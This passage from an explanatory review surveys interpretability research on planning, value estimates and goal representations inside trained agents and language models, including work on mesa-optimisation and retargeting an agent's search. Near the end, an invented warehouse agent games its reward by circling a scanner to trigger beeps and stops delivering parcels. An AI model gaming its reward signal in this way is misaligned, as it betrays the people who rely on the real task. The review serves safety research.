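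Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a level with two routes to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The six extra pushes on the longer route would reduce the reward by at least 0.6. The researchers started the network with part of each route already in its memory, ending two squares short of the target. The network kept the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger activation, and deleted the shorter one. When the longer route started three squares short and the shorter one still two, the network kept the shorter one.

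The agent normally takes short routes because it usually completes them first. Its kernels extend a route one square at a time, and once a route connects the box to a target, it suppresses the others. The preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search, not from a score for each route. The evidence comes from one specially prepared level, but it fits the kernels that the researchers had already described. Someone watching only ordinary games could easily conclude that the agent compares the lengths of its plans.

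The network also has an explicit value estimate, its final block's prediction of future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this prediction probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network estimates how many steps remain but doesn't use this estimate to choose between routes.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 paper counted an algorithm as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this, because a probe for the value of each plan failed and the thinking time a level needed didn't correlate with the number of positions A\* examined on it. The later work found that the agent holds competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism that selects one, which the earlier work had missed.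 However, the selection depends on how strong a route's activations are and how soon it connects, not on a predicted outcome for the whole plan.

### A model organism of mesa-optimisation

In biology, a model organism is a species that researchers study because it is convenient and shares important features with others. Taufeeque and colleagues present their agent as a model organism of mesa-optimisation, small enough to take apart. They argue that it settles whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist, because training produced an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs from the training reward. In the slides for a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues a little more cautiously describe the learned function as "sort of a value function".

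The claim is strongest for the planning process and weaker for the objective, because nobody has found a separate representation of the goal that the planner uses. Encoder kernels introduce the goal by raising activations next to targets, so it is built into how routes begin. The goal never changed during training, so training did not favor keeping it separate from the planning process.

If a target is in a different place, the agent plans a different route, so its search is retargetable in a narrow sense. But its goal is always to put the boxes on the targets, and there is no obvious way to instruct it, for example, to keep boxes away from a doorway. The interventions described so far changed the agent's route or next action, but not what counted as success.

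*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier post from FAR AI, describes a network trained on small mazes in which only one path joins any two points. The network spreads negative values from the dead ends until only the right path remains. The post concludes that the network is technically a learned optimiser, because it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable optimisers. The Sokoban agent handles a harder problem, with competing routes and irreversible mistakes, but it too has only one kind of goal.

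Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch with the training reward is also benign. On ordinary levels, the first route to connect is usually short, so the agent does roughly what the reward encouraged. Its learned selection rule differs from the training signal, but the agent is not pursuing a goal that its designers would reject.

### Other Sokoban agents

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained agent with the same architecture. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes did far better on the network's memory than on the raw board. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the plans they decoded kept improving. Several plans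 grew at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. This suggested the search from both ends that Taufeeque and colleagues later traced in the weights.

To check whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then edited the agent's memory to make it take the long route. The edits worked for walking routes in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, and for box routes in 56% of levels at the first layer and 81% at the third. Edits of similar size in random directions worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so some of the successes at the weaker layers may come from disruption. At the third layer, however, random edits moved only 4% of boxes onto the long route.

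Bush and colleagues' edits to walking routes worked much better than edits with the 2024 agent-movement probe, which changed the action in at most 20.7% of cases. Much of the difference probably comes from the levels. Their hand-built levels offered a free choice between two walking routes, while the 2024 test used difficult standard levels, where the box plan often determines where the agent must go.

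*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares recurrent Sokoban networks of different depths. A four-layer network began a level with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and both solved nearly the same share of levels. A network can therefore spread one planning computation over several moves, as the agent that walks in circles does.

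### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence from a larger game comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them.

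For each puzzle, the activations for one square were replaced with activations from a slightly altered position. When this was done in a middle layer for the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply, the odds of the correct move fell by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from a square not directly involved was equivalent to a drop to 37%. A probe could also identify the player's move after the reply with 92% accuracy. The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose the present one, at least in difficult positions with one best line.

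Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that a chess-playing network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. Considering several lines is closer to search than following only one.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a move from each layer's activations and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected look-ahead in these positions. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and later layers replaced it with a safer move. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

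The researchers fed the network the two resulting positions and compared its value estimates, which predict the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, the estimate was higher for the position after the correct move. In those cases, the estimate could have guided the network to the right move, but something else determined its choice.

### Planning inside language models

Evidence of planning in language models is less direct, because a model's activations may predict a later word even if the model isn't planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* criticises earlier studies for treating a successful probe as proof of planning. It requires that the model have a representation that causes it to write the later word, and that it work backwards from that word to a context in which the word fits. Its main example of causal evidence is a 2025 study of rhyming couplets by Jack Lindsey and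 colleagues, who found that the model represented a planned rhyme before writing it. Altering this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also looks for causal evidence, and examines where in the network the planning information is located and whether it moves during a forward pass.

How far ahead language models plan seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found different planning horizons for artificial grammars, path-finding and ordinary text. The models also kept information about correct continuations they didn't use, loosely like the competing routes in the Sokoban agent. But this doesn't show that the models compare those alternatives with the continuation they choose.

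*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that activations in Llama and Qwen models predicted the next few items of a random sequence, but the predictions were much weaker for items further ahead. They became much stronger as the context got longer, which the paper attributes partly to the output converging on a pattern. A longer context could also make later items easier to predict without any planning.

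It is also unclear how much of a written chain of reasoning a model plans before it starts. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes the existing evidence as seemingly conflicting and uses probes to test whether hidden states contain an outline of the whole argument or only support the next steps.

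## Finding and changing an agent's values and goals

The Sokoban agent predicts its future reward, but its planner doesn't use the prediction to choose between routes. A researcher who found only the prediction could easily mistake it for the agent's goal. What an agent pursues depends on the scores or habits that determine its actions, which may be elsewhere in the network. Experiments on language models and small game-playing agents have found activations that predict success and edits that redirect behaviour. None of the experiments described here found a single place in a network where a researcher could replace the agent's goal with any other.

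### Evidence for rewards, values and utilities

Suppose a delivery robot earns one point of reward in training for each parcel it leaves at the right door. This rule is in the training code. To show that the network also contains a copy of it, a researcher needs to find an activation that responds to the correct delivery itself. An activation that already rises as the robot nears the door is more likely to be a value estimate.

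To show that a network has a value estimate, researchers need a probe that predicts later success better from the network's activations than from its raw input. If a robot often fails on long journeys, for example, the distance in its instructions may be enough to predict success.

Showing that part of a network represents utilities requires evidence from an intervention. If part of a delivery robot's network scores door A and door B, raising B's score above A's should send the robot to B without changing what it knows about where the doors are. Deleting the part is a weaker test, because the robot would also stop delivering parcels if the deleted part held its map.

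### Goals that are too complex to write down

In chess the rules define a win, so a programmer can write the utility function by hand. Beren Millidge thinks this is very difficult or impossible for complex real-world goals. He concludes that an agent with such a goal must learn its utility function, or reward model, from examples of situations and their scores.

A programmer who wants a robot to keep a kitchen clean could write a function that scores the robot by counting the dirty plates in its camera images. But the robot could then get a perfect score by facing the wall, and a new camera might break the function. The programmer could instead score the robot's internal estimate of the state of the kitchen, which includes plates that are out of view. That requires knowing in advance which internal variables stand for dirty plates. If the robot later learned a better way to represent the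 kitchen, a fixed function would still use the old variables, which might now stand for something else.

A learned utility function can change along with the rest of the agent, and people can correct it with further examples. It can also drift as the agent has new experiences, and it will contain errors that a planner tends to find. Suppose the function scores 999 of 1,000 possible plans correctly but gives one useless plan the highest score. A planner that considers ten plans at random has a 1% chance of picking the useless one, while one that considers all 1,000 will always pick it.

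Millidge expects a planner that exploits such errors to behave incoherently rather than skilfully pursue an alien goal. He also expects learned utilities to generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities, since both come from the same kind of training. He admits he can't prove that hand-written utilities are impossible.

The argument applies most directly to agents that plan over imagined futures, because the environment doesn't provide rewards for those futures. A trained model-free agent may not need to score anything, because learned habits can be enough. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for a learned utility component in planners, but it doesn't show that every capable agent has one.

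### Neurons that predict success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value estimates inside language models. At each layer, a language model represents its progress through a text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers call each position in this list a neuron. Their "value neurons" are the positions that best predict whether the model will answer correctly, and their "dopamine neurons" best predict sudden changes in its chances of doing so. The names come from brain cells with similar roles, but the researchers don't claim a biological correspondence.

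They give a theoretical reason to expect such information. Consider an idealised agent that picks better actions more often, according to the formula

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q is the expected return from that action, V is the value of the state, and τ sets how random the agent is. The policy therefore encodes how much each action's Q differs from V. It doesn't encode V, because adding 10 to V and to every Q leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Xu and colleagues offer the formula as motivation, not as a proof.

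The value probe is trained on a model's answers to problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a small two-layer network that estimates the final reward from the model's hidden state at one layer. Its training uses temporal differences, the gaps between successive estimates. If the estimates during an answer are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and the answer turns out to be right, the differences are +0.1 and −0.3, followed by +0.7 between the last estimate and the actual reward. (The method also discounts later estimates, but by only one part in 100,000.) The squares of these differences add up to 0.59. Training adjusts the probe to reduce that total over many answers, which brings successive estimates closer together and the last one closer to the actual reward.

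Xu and colleagues then ranked the positions in the hidden state by the total size of the probe's weights on them and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. They tested the reduced probe on the hidden state just before the model began its answer and measured its AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problem the model will solve than to one it won't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC stayed roughly level even with less than 1% of the positions left. They found the same pattern in several families of models and on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

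A few positions are enough to read the estimate, but the network may also store it elsewhere. Similarly, if forty thermometers in a room show the same temperature, one is enough to read it, and the others still show it if that one is removed.

The predictions made before an answer are also fairly weak. Across four models and two benchmarks, the average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for a method that used only the length of the question. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard a question looks. When Xu and colleagues applied the method at the end of an answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

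For the dopamine neurons, the researchers split answers into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If three of ten completions are correct before a paragraph and eight of ten are correct after it, the paragraph has a temporal-difference error of +0.5. A second probe learned to predict this error from the average activations over the paragraph. The researchers used only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction. In one model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged a weak 0.28 across layers, and was lower with the other three thresholds they tried. The pattern is clearer in their best examples, where the activation at position 1,517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

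### What happens without the value neurons

Xu and colleagues studied a Qwen model with seven billion parameters that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy after they zeroed 1% of the positions, chosen in four ways.

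| Layer | Value neurons | Random positions | Positions from a next-token probe | Positions chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The next-token probe had the same design as the value probe, but Xu and colleagues trained it on a task unrelated to reward. Wanda is an existing method for deciding which parts of a network matter most. Removing the value neurons lowered accuracy far more than any of these alternatives did, so the drop doesn't come simply from losing 1% of a layer.

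To find out whether the damage was specific to reasoning, the researchers zeroed the value neurons in layer 2 and tested other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy changed little, from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

This pattern fits the idea that reasoning depends on a running estimate of success, but answer length could also explain some of it. If the missing positions gave each token a one-in-a-thousand chance of derailing the answer, a 20-token factual answer would be derailed about 2% of the time and a 700-token solution about half the time. The recall tests also covered only layer 2. In layer 5, where accuracy on MATH500 fell almost to zero, the model may have lost much more than its estimate of success.

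Another problem is that the probe may tend to select positions in the hidden state with unusually large activations. Zeroing such positions can disrupt a model whatever information they hold, so the experiment could be measuring that disruption. Xu and colleagues tested this by zeroing four kinds of unusually large or influential positions. The most damaging kind reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8%, while zeroing the value neurons reduced it to 37.0%. However, they made this comparison only in layer 2, and they still list the overlap with large activations as a possible confound.

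Xu and colleagues also don't know whether a probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers would select the same neurons. They refer to causal evidence in the abstract, but when they discuss the experiments they more accurately call them preliminary and not conclusive. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but don't report its results.

### The same neurons in different tasks

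If value neurons belong to a model and not to one dataset, probes trained on different datasets should select many of the same positions. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of positions as the number in both divided by the number in at least one. They compared the sets selected using GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In all three layers they examined, every pair of sets overlapped more than expected by chance. In many comparisons, the overlap rose sharply as they narrowed the sets to the top few per cent.

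The overlap between related models was also high. For the top 1%, a base model's overlap with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning was 0.283 and 0.290, against 0.005 by chance. Two sets of 40 positions with an overlap of 0.283 would share about 18. The base model therefore had much of this information before reinforcement learning.

The next-token probe's overlap with the value neurons was 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance. This makes it less likely that a probe trained on any task would have picked the value neurons. Such overlap could otherwise have come from probes favoring large activations, which tend to occur at the same positions whatever the task.

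The ablation adds some evidence of reuse, because neurons the researchers found using mathematics problems also mattered for science questions. In another model, a value probe trained on MATH500 predicted success on GSM8K with an AUC of 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from predicting with question length.

### Predicting success is not wanting it

An agent can contain an accurate value estimate that it doesn't use to choose actions. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a network with two outputs, one that gives the probabilities of actions and one, called the critic, that estimates value. During training, an action becomes more likely if it leads to a better result than the critic predicted. After training, engineers can delete the critic's output and the agent will act exactly as before.

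The value neurons affect what a language model writes, but they don't necessarily encode a preference for correct answers. A model could use an estimate of its chance of answering correctly to decide when to check a step or how confidently to phrase a reply.

A better test of preference would raise the signal for one possible continuation, lower it for another and check whether the model switches. Xu and colleagues leave such targeted steering to future work. Instead, they added an external selection step. At the end of each paragraph, a model produced four candidate continuations, and the researchers kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% for a random choice among the four. The probe works as a utility component in the combined system because its scores decide which continuation is kept.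 The result shows that the signal is useful for choosing continuations, but because the researchers added the selection step, it doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal to choose.

*How's it going* (2026), a New York University study involving the philosopher David Chalmers and the machine-learning researcher Pavel Izmailov, examines how reinforcement learning affects signals like these. The researchers trained language models in mazes made of emoji chosen for their lack of emotional associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty and a third nothing. The researchers calculated one direction from the activations before moves to the rewarded emoji and another from those before moves to the punished emoji. Each direction is a pattern that they could add to the activations of any prompt. The two directions were roughly opposite.

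Adding these patterns changed the sentiment and confidence of the models' answers and how often the models backtracked or refused. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the rewarded pattern was more active for right answers and the punished pattern for wrong ones, even among answers with similar confidence. The patterns had the same effects in models that had never seen the maze, and the effects persisted when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji.

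Reinforcement learning seems to have linked the maze to a signal the models already had for "going well" or "going badly". This is evidence that training on a new task can reuse an existing component. This doesn't show that the models want the rewarded emoji. One of the researchers, answering a reader's question, doubted that a model "likes" the emoji outside the maze, and said the team hadn't studied this rigorously.

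### Retargeting the search

If an agent's search process takes its goal as an input, people could make the agent safer by replacing that input. Wentworth (2022) calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find the agent's search process and its internal concept of a suitable goal, then make that concept the search's goal. The goal could be human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction.

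The strategy assumes that the model has a usable concept of the intended goal and that training has produced a retargetable search process. The first assumption would follow from some version of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2023) describes as the claim that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If both assumptions hold, setting the model's goal is like entering a hospital as the destination in a route planner whose map already shows it.

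If retargeting worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of making a model's internal objective match the one its designers chose. The designers would still have to choose a good objective. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that researchers would have to express the target in the model's own concepts rather than find it there ready-made. And he expects them to have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, to keep a half-formed search process from doing harm with a bad goal.

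Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disputed the second assumption in a comment exchange on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, later collected in *Highlights* (2023). Shah thinks the systems people care about probably won't contain a retargetable search process. He regards the assumption that they will as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Like Vendrov, he expects training to favour efficient computation, so most of a system's computation may go into generating a relatively small number of plans. If those plans all come from habits suited to the old goal, a system given a new goal can only choose the least bad of them.

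Wentworth's reply drew on his argument that general methods can generate heuristics and that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Shah then described a system that sets itself subgoals and passes each one to a search routine. It isn't obvious what to retarget in such a system, because another part of it keeps giving the search new goals. Wentworth answered that researchers should change only the outermost call, the one that starts the whole process, and leave the search free to set subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained model could have this design and that his point about efficiency didn't clearly count against it. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

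Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialised knowledge of how to win. If its goal instead involved pawns, its judgement of positions would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would need recalculating. The same search would be far less effective. A retargeted system might therefore lose to competitors that had learned heuristics for their own goals from the start. This objection holds even if a search process exists and researchers can find it.

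People are the best example in support of Wentworth's view. He mentions a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, write public explanations of grant decisions and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. One person can take on all these goals without years of practice at each. But Wentworth also thinks most people act on stored habits most of the time, so even a mind with a general search process may not use it for much of what it does.

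Wentworth suggests that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. This is limited reassurance, because an agent can pursue a harmful goal through learned responses alone. Such a system would also have no search process to retarget. Methods such as debate, in which models argue before a judge, don't need a search process, and Shah prefers them partly because they can use much weaker tools for reading networks.

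### Moving the cheese

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) treats finding what sets the goal of an agent's search and choosing a good goal as separate problems. It proposes to study the first problem in toy agents to begin with. Results from one such agent were already partly encouraging.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

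Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese was still related to the agent's choice after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path. An agent influenced only by path length would ignore straight-line distance, since walls can make nearby cheese hard to reach. The researchers concluded that the agent has at least two goals and is more likely to pursue the cheese when it sees it close by.

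About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that were active near the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

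In the simplest edit, the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive number. The agent often walked towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't always work, and it was harder to send the agent to places far from its usual path to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the typical probability of each correct step toward it. On 13 × 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those probabilities, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively, though it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in other ways.

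Mini and colleagues describe these channels as retargetable goal representations, but the edit could also be changing the agent's beliefs. If someone moves the airport on a route planner's map, the planner will send drivers to the wrong place even though its destination is still the airport. Likewise, the maze agent may still be seeking cheese but have false information about where it is. If the edit had clearly changed the agent's goal, the agent would seek something else, or avoid cheese, while still registering the cheese's location correctly. The experiment shows that the cheese's position influences the agent through a few identifiable channels, but it doesn't separate a component that values cheese from one that locates it.

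### Grafting new goals into a Craftax agent

A 2025 study, published as both *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* and *Searching for Goals*, aimed to test Wentworth's strategy on an agent with a wider range of tasks. The agent is a transformer with about five million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. It earns rewards for many achievements, which require it to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. Many tasks depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author chose the game because it seemed likely to encourage the agent to develop a general ability to plan towards different goals.

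The author first looked for goals in the activations by training linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. If the agent is holding wood and standing beside a crafting table, its next action is easy to guess without looking inside the network. Steering the agent with the directions the probes had learned also did not make it pursue other goals.

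The author takes this as evidence that the agent doesn't represent its goals explicitly. A more cautious conclusion is that a linear probe can't read these particular goals better from the activations than from the input. The author could have missed a goal that the network encodes in a more complicated way or divides up differently.

Changing the weights worked much better. The author trained 12 copies of the agent for a further 50 million steps, each with a reward for a different goal, such as killing cows, making torches, gathering coal or placing stone on water. A penalty discouraged changes to the weights. The author then took the weights that had changed most in a copy and transplanted only those into the original agent. Depending on the goal, transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original agent to score as well as the retrained copy.

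The method probably explains part of this concentration, because it penalises changes and so favours altering few weights. But the choice of weights wasn't arbitrary. When the author repeated the training for one reward with five different sets of game worlds, many of the same weights changed most each time, whereas random selections would have had almost none in common. The overlap between different goals also made sense. For example, hunting zombies and hunting skeletons require similar skills, and the top 0.5% of weights for each goal overlapped heavily. Two random selections of that size, 25,000 weights each, would share only about 125.

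When the author transplanted the weights for two goals at once, averaging any weights that both sets included, the agent pursued both goals for most pairs. These sets of weights are fairly modular by the functional test, because adding one usually leaves the effect of another largely intact.

The author nevertheless concludes that the agent has no general planner with a slot for its goal. If it had one, entering "coal" or "cows" should redirect the same machinery. Instead, the experiment found different weights for different goals, and only by training the agent on each new reward. The author describes the result as a set of partly retargetable reflexes. On this reading, training the agent to gather coal mainly strengthens existing habits, such as approaching and mining coal when it comes into view, and the agent doesn't have to make a long plan to get it.

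The choice of goals fits this reading, because the agent had already learned to do most of these tasks in ordinary play or had reason to do them along the way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one can add a goal unrelated to what the agent already does. It also doesn't rule out a small evaluation circuit for each goal that scores possible actions. The author finds this plausible and the results on it inconclusive, but doubts that such scores would come from long-term planning.

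The agent may lack a slot because, like the Sokoban agent, it trained under one fixed set of rewards and never received a goal as a separate input. The author suggests that agents built on language models may be easier to redirect because they have learned about many possible goals from text. These agents also receive different goals as instructions in their prompts. A fairer test for a slot would use an agent trained with many different goals as inputs, and check whether editing the same small set of activations could switch it between those goals and also to a goal it never received in training.

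## How components carry over to new tasks, and when the wrong goal comes with them

The Craftax agent was trained under one fixed set of rewards, and experiments found no single place in it to enter a new goal. Agents that learn several tasks benefit more from reusing their parts. The possible failures depend on whether an agent keeps its world model, its utility component or its search process.

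### What carries over with each part

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to deliver parcels and now has to count stock. Its knowledge of the aisles and of its own braking distance is still correct, so it doesn't have to learn to get around again. But if every parcel came from the lower shelves, it may not know what is on the upper ones, just as the commuter's agent never learned the bridge heights. Its world model may also contain part of the old goal, as the route planner's map did when it recorded a toll motorway as slow.

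Now suppose the robot moves to another building and keeps its utility component. It will rank outcomes as it did before, which is useful if the component scores deliveries. But the component may score a proxy, such as the sound of a door closing behind the customer. If the doors in the new building close on a timer, the robot will wait beside them instead of making deliveries. This is goal misgeneralisation rather than a loss of skill, because the robot may still navigate perfectly.

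A search process given an unfamiliar goal can still use its general methods and what it has learned about bottlenecks in the building, but heuristics that suited only the old goal can mislead it. A delivery planner may have learned to ignore empty aisles, which saves time on deliveries but rules out the best plans for finding empty shelves. A strong search is also more likely to find plans that exploit errors in a badly stated goal.

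Engineers can test a world model by checking whether its predictions come true. This doesn't test whether the utility component scores the right things, and improving the world model can make a bad utility component more harmful.

### A better world model and a worse result

In an invented example, a warehouse agent scores one point each time the scanner at the delivery bay beeps. When it tries to deliver a parcel the ordinary way, the parcel is delivered and the scanner beeps with probability 0.95; otherwise neither happens. The agent could instead circle the scanner while holding a parcel, which always triggers one beep but delivers nothing. It has a separate world model, utility component and search process, and it chooses the plan with the higher expected number of beeps.

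At first, the agent has a weak world model that has never encountered circling and predicts only a 10% chance that circling will lead to a beep. Engineers then install a better model.

| | Deliver normally | Circle the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a beep, according to the weak world model | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a beep, according to the better world model | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Actual chance of a delivery | 0.95 | 0 |

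Replacing the weak world model with the better one makes the agent circle the scanner instead of delivering parcels. Its own score rises from 0.95 to 1, while its true performance falls from 0.95 to 0. The utility component doesn't change. It was already flawed, but an error in the weak world model kept the flaw from affecting the agent's behaviour.

The failure can also happen without warning. If the predicted chance of a beep from circling rises gradually from 0.10 to 0.94, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but at 0.96 it stops delivering. Engineers who improve the world model in small steps and count deliveries after each one would see no decline until the deliveries stopped. A stronger search process could have the same effect if the old one had never considered circling.

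Because the utility component is separate, engineers can try to repair it without retraining the rest of the agent. Suppose they add w points for each actual delivery. Normal delivery is then worth 0.95 × (1 + w), which exceeds the 1 point for circling if w is more than about 0.053. But if the agent finds a way to circle that gives two beeps, w has to be more than about 1.11. Scoring only deliveries would be safer than balancing them against beeps. Either repair requires a world model that predicts deliveries as well as beeps.

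An agent that acted from habit might keep delivering even with better predictions, because it wouldn't use them to choose its actions. The example therefore assumes that the agent's parts are separate and that it plans with them. Experiments on trained networks give some evidence that parts can be reused, though mostly for tasks simpler than planning.

### Two tasks that share a circuit

In a language model, a circuit is the set of parts that together produce one behaviour. Many of those parts are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model.

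The first task is to finish sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a ring to". Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. Inhibition heads then reduce later heads' attention to "Tom", and mover heads copy the remaining name, "Anna". The second task, Colored Objects, gives the colours of three objects and asks for the colour of one. Some heads detect that the object in the question appeared earlier, others pass on which object it is, and mover heads copy a colour.

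Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each stage of two tasks. Of the 32 heads this selected, 25 (78%) were important for both tasks. Not every pair of tasks overlaps this much. The researchers point out that the circuit an earlier study found for judging which of two numbers is greater has essentially no overlap with the circuit for names.

The model always preferred the right name in the first task, but chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time in the second. Its inhibition heads were active in the colour task but didn't single out the wrong colours. Replacing their activations with those from another prompt even increased the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 1% to 3%. This is a small, harmless example of a component operating on a new task without the information it needs.

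The researchers then forced the three inhibition heads, and one other head that makes a word less likely, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. This shows that the connection between the inhibition heads and the mover heads works in both tasks. However, the researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done so well unaided.

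This is better evidence of reuse than overlap alone, but to call the circuit a module, the researchers would also need to show that removing it spares unrelated abilities. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises another difficulty. The two kinds of prompt it compares both ask for a yes or a no, so the heads they share might weigh the evidence or might only produce the answer. Similarly, both of Merullo and colleagues' tasks end with copying a word from the prompt, and the heads that copy are among the clearest overlaps. The 2026 paper concludes that researchers starting a new experiment should not presume whether components are reused.

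### Fifteen tasks in one recurrent network

Experiments on recurrent networks come closer to testing for reusable modules, because the researchers removed parts of the networks and also taught them new tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained small networks on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it during a delay and responds in the same direction. In an "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input tells the network which task it is doing.

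Driscoll and colleagues looked for dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity that perform a particular computation. For example, a network can remember a direction by settling into one of a ring of stable states, where each position stands for a direction. The researchers gradually changed the task input from one task to another and found that the same ring often persisted. When a task required remembering only a category, the network used a different motif, with one stable state for each category.

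Removing clusters of units gave further evidence for the motifs. When the researchers zeroed one cluster, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Zeroing another mainly harmed the "anti" tasks. The clusters didn't match the motifs perfectly, and for some motifs the researchers had to remove two neighbouring clusters together.

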